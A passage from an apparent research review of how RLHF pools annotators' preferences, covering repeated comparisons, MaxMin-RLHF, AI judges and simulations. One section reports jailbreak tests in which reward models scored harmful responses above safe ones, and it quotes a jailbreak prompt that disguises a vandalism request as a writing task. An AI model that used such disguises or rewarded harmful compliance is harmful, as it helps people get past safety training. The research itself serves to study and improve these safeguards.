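$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

One comparison per person is enough to estimate only the first term, while *d* comparisons of the same pair by the same person are enough to estimate the first *d* terms. In the rescaled grant example, the true reward differences are 5 for the minority and 0.5 for the majority, a ratio of ten to one. Using only the first term reduces this ratio to about four to one, so strong preferences count for too little. With ten comparisons per person, the ratio is 5.7 to one.

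Let Δ be the smallest gap in average value between any two chatbots on a leaderboard. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank them correctly grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that no method can improve on this rate. A simpler method that averages each person's estimated reward difference, capped at the largest possible value, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. One of their methods varies the number of comparisons at random and needs only a constant number on average.

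These results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, but people may remember what they chose. They also assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Leaderboards currently collect too little data per person. A January 2024 LMArena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose as additional evidence. The method relies on a psychological model in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. It assumes everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious annotator could look indifferent.

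### Jailbreaks and mixed objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured one effect of pooling by testing reward models on jailbreaks. They collected 187 pairs of ChatGPT and Claude responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Trained on | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on Helpful |
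| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Adding helpfulness labels to harmlessness labels raised the standard model's jailbreak rate from 3.7% to 25.1%, or from 7 pairs to 47. The standard error of the higher rate is about 3 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the increase. But the model trained only on Harmless did no better than guessing on Helpful, so developers can't simply drop the helpfulness data.

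These rates come from the partly relabelled version of HH-RLHF, not the dataset as released. In the relabelled version, the prompts do not reveal the objective. Jailbreak prompts can hide the objective in a similar way. One test prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which makes a request for help with vandalism look like a writing task.

The "low score" rows use the 1st percentile of each response's predicted scores instead of the average, which penalises responses that do badly under one of the objectives. With the categorical model, this cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on Helpful. The mean-and-variance model's jailbreak rate of 20.3% is weaker evidence because it is only nine pairs better than the standard model's. For safety training, keeping the objectives separate is still the more direct solution if developers know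 which labels belong to which objective.

### AI judges on pairs that divide people

Developers often evaluate chatbots with an AI judge, a language model that compares two responses and either picks a winner or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on pairs that several people had labelled and recorded how often it picked a winner.

| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
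| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

In MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it picked a winner 7 points less often on pairs where people disagreed, but this difference disappeared when people on both sides had significant preferences. The researchers did not train the judge on either dataset, so the result concerns evaluation rather than reward model training.

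A judge that always picks a side can favour one policy over an equally defensible one. On MultiPref pairs where people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying 68% of the time and refusing 18% of the time. On the divisive WildBench prompts where some chatbots complied and others refused, the benchmark's own judge favoured complying every time. Chatbots that asked for clarification of an ambiguous prompt lost five out of six times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, though a benchmark without them could not show how chatbots handle disagreement.

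### Minorities and MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward model. Suppose a group makes up a share η of the population, and ε measures how far its preferences are from those of the others. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0 if they always choose alike. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, the distance between the pooled model's weights and the group's own weights is at least

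$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

where *D* limits the size of the features. For two groups in a ratio of 10 to 1, this minimum is ten times as large for the minority as for the majority. The researchers then show that a distance between the weights implies a loss of reward for the group when developers train a language model on the pooled scores. The theorem shows that one model can't fit every group perfectly, not that a pooled model must be bad for all of them.

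Their alternative is to choose the language model π that does best for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r<sub>u</sub>* is group *u*'s reward, and the last term penalises drift from the original model. The method first uses expectation–maximisation to sort annotators into groups and trains a reward model for each group. At each step after that, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

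Chakraborty and colleagues measured the harm from pooling by having GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different preferences and training one reward model on various mixtures of the two groups' feedback.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Reported overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
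| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

At a ratio of only 2 to 1, accuracy for the minority fell to about the level of guessing. The problem is visible in the reported overall accuracy because it weights both groups equally, but a developer's test set would normally have the same mixture as the training data. At 10 to 1, overall accuracy on such a test set would be 68.9%, slightly higher than at 1 to 1, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

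The evidence for the new method is less clear. For one pair of groups, a language model trained with it beat the original model on 57.5% of prompts by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. Ordinary training on a 1-to-1 mixture achieved 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

Shirali and colleagues object more fundamentally that preference data alone do not determine what the max-min objective should choose. Adding the same number to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices, but it can change which group appears to be worst off. Researchers would need some other way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale. The objective also gives a very small group with unusual preferences as much influence as a large one.

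### A simulation with built-in groups

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (August 2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who made 971 comparisons. One group of 20 preferred concise answers, another detailed ones and the third technical ones. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons was right 46.9% of the time. When the researchers sorted the annotators into three clusters and trained a separate model for each, accuracy rose to 67.9%.

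The pooled model favoured one of the three groups, ranking 56.2% of pairs correctly for that group and about 41% for each of the other two. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the low pooled accuracy to a majority that dominates two minorities, but all three groups were the same size. They also describe the setting as noise-free, although the simulated annotators followed their group's preference only 80–85% of the time.

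The test also used only about 240 comparisons, so 46.9% is only one standard error below chance. The reward model had 768 inputs and about 730 training comparisons, so it may have fitted quirks of individual pairs. If the researchers clustered the test annotators using the same choices that they then predicted, the 67.9% is too high.

Researchers can use a simulation like this to test whether a method finds known groups and to study how the damage changes with the groups' sizes. It can't show that real annotators fall into such groups or that pooling real data causes a 21-point drop, because the researchers decided how much the groups would conflict. The same limitation applies to the GPT-4 annotators in *MaxMin-RLHF*.

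### The case for pooling

Pooling gives the reward model more examples of the preferences that people share. Suppose two sources each have *n* pairs and researchers want to estimate the weight each source gives a feature. With a typical contrast between the responses in a pair, a separate estimate has a standard error of about 2/√*n*. Pooling halves the variance but pulls each estimate halfway towards the other source's weight. It reduces the typical error if the true weights differ by less than √(8/*n*), which is 0.2 for 200 pairs and 0.02 for 20,000. Pooling is therefore most useful when data are scarce and the sources are similar.

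The same trade-off applies to individual annotators. In Community Alignment, the spread between annotators in their preference for outdoor activities (0.07) is much smaller than the standard error of the median annotator's slope (0.24), so the group average is a better guide to most people's preferences than their own few choices. The spread is larger for the preference for paragraphs over lists (0.42), and a person's own choices are more informative there. Combining the group average with a person's own choices would usually be better than using either alone.

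Pooling also averages out mistakes that don't favour any particular kind of response. If everyone prefers A to B, the Borda count always ranks A higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that this guarantee holds in the classical voting setting, but that reward models limited to a weighted sum of features cannot reproduce the Borda count. A reward model with too few features could therefore rank B above A even when everyone prefers A.

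Anthropic's experiments on HH-RLHF showed that larger models lose less accuracy from pooling. But the Borda theorem assumes a model with unlimited capacity, and even that model can't distinguish students who need the Pell Grant from those who don't if their prompts are the same. Reweighting the sources with a method such as MORE can improve calibration, but the model still ranks responses the same way for everybody.

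How much mixing matters depends on what developers use the reward model's scores for. Pooled feedback works well for teaching a model to avoid garbled text or broken code, which hardly anyone wants, but it is a poor basis for deciding how long every answer should be or whether to include information that only a few users need.
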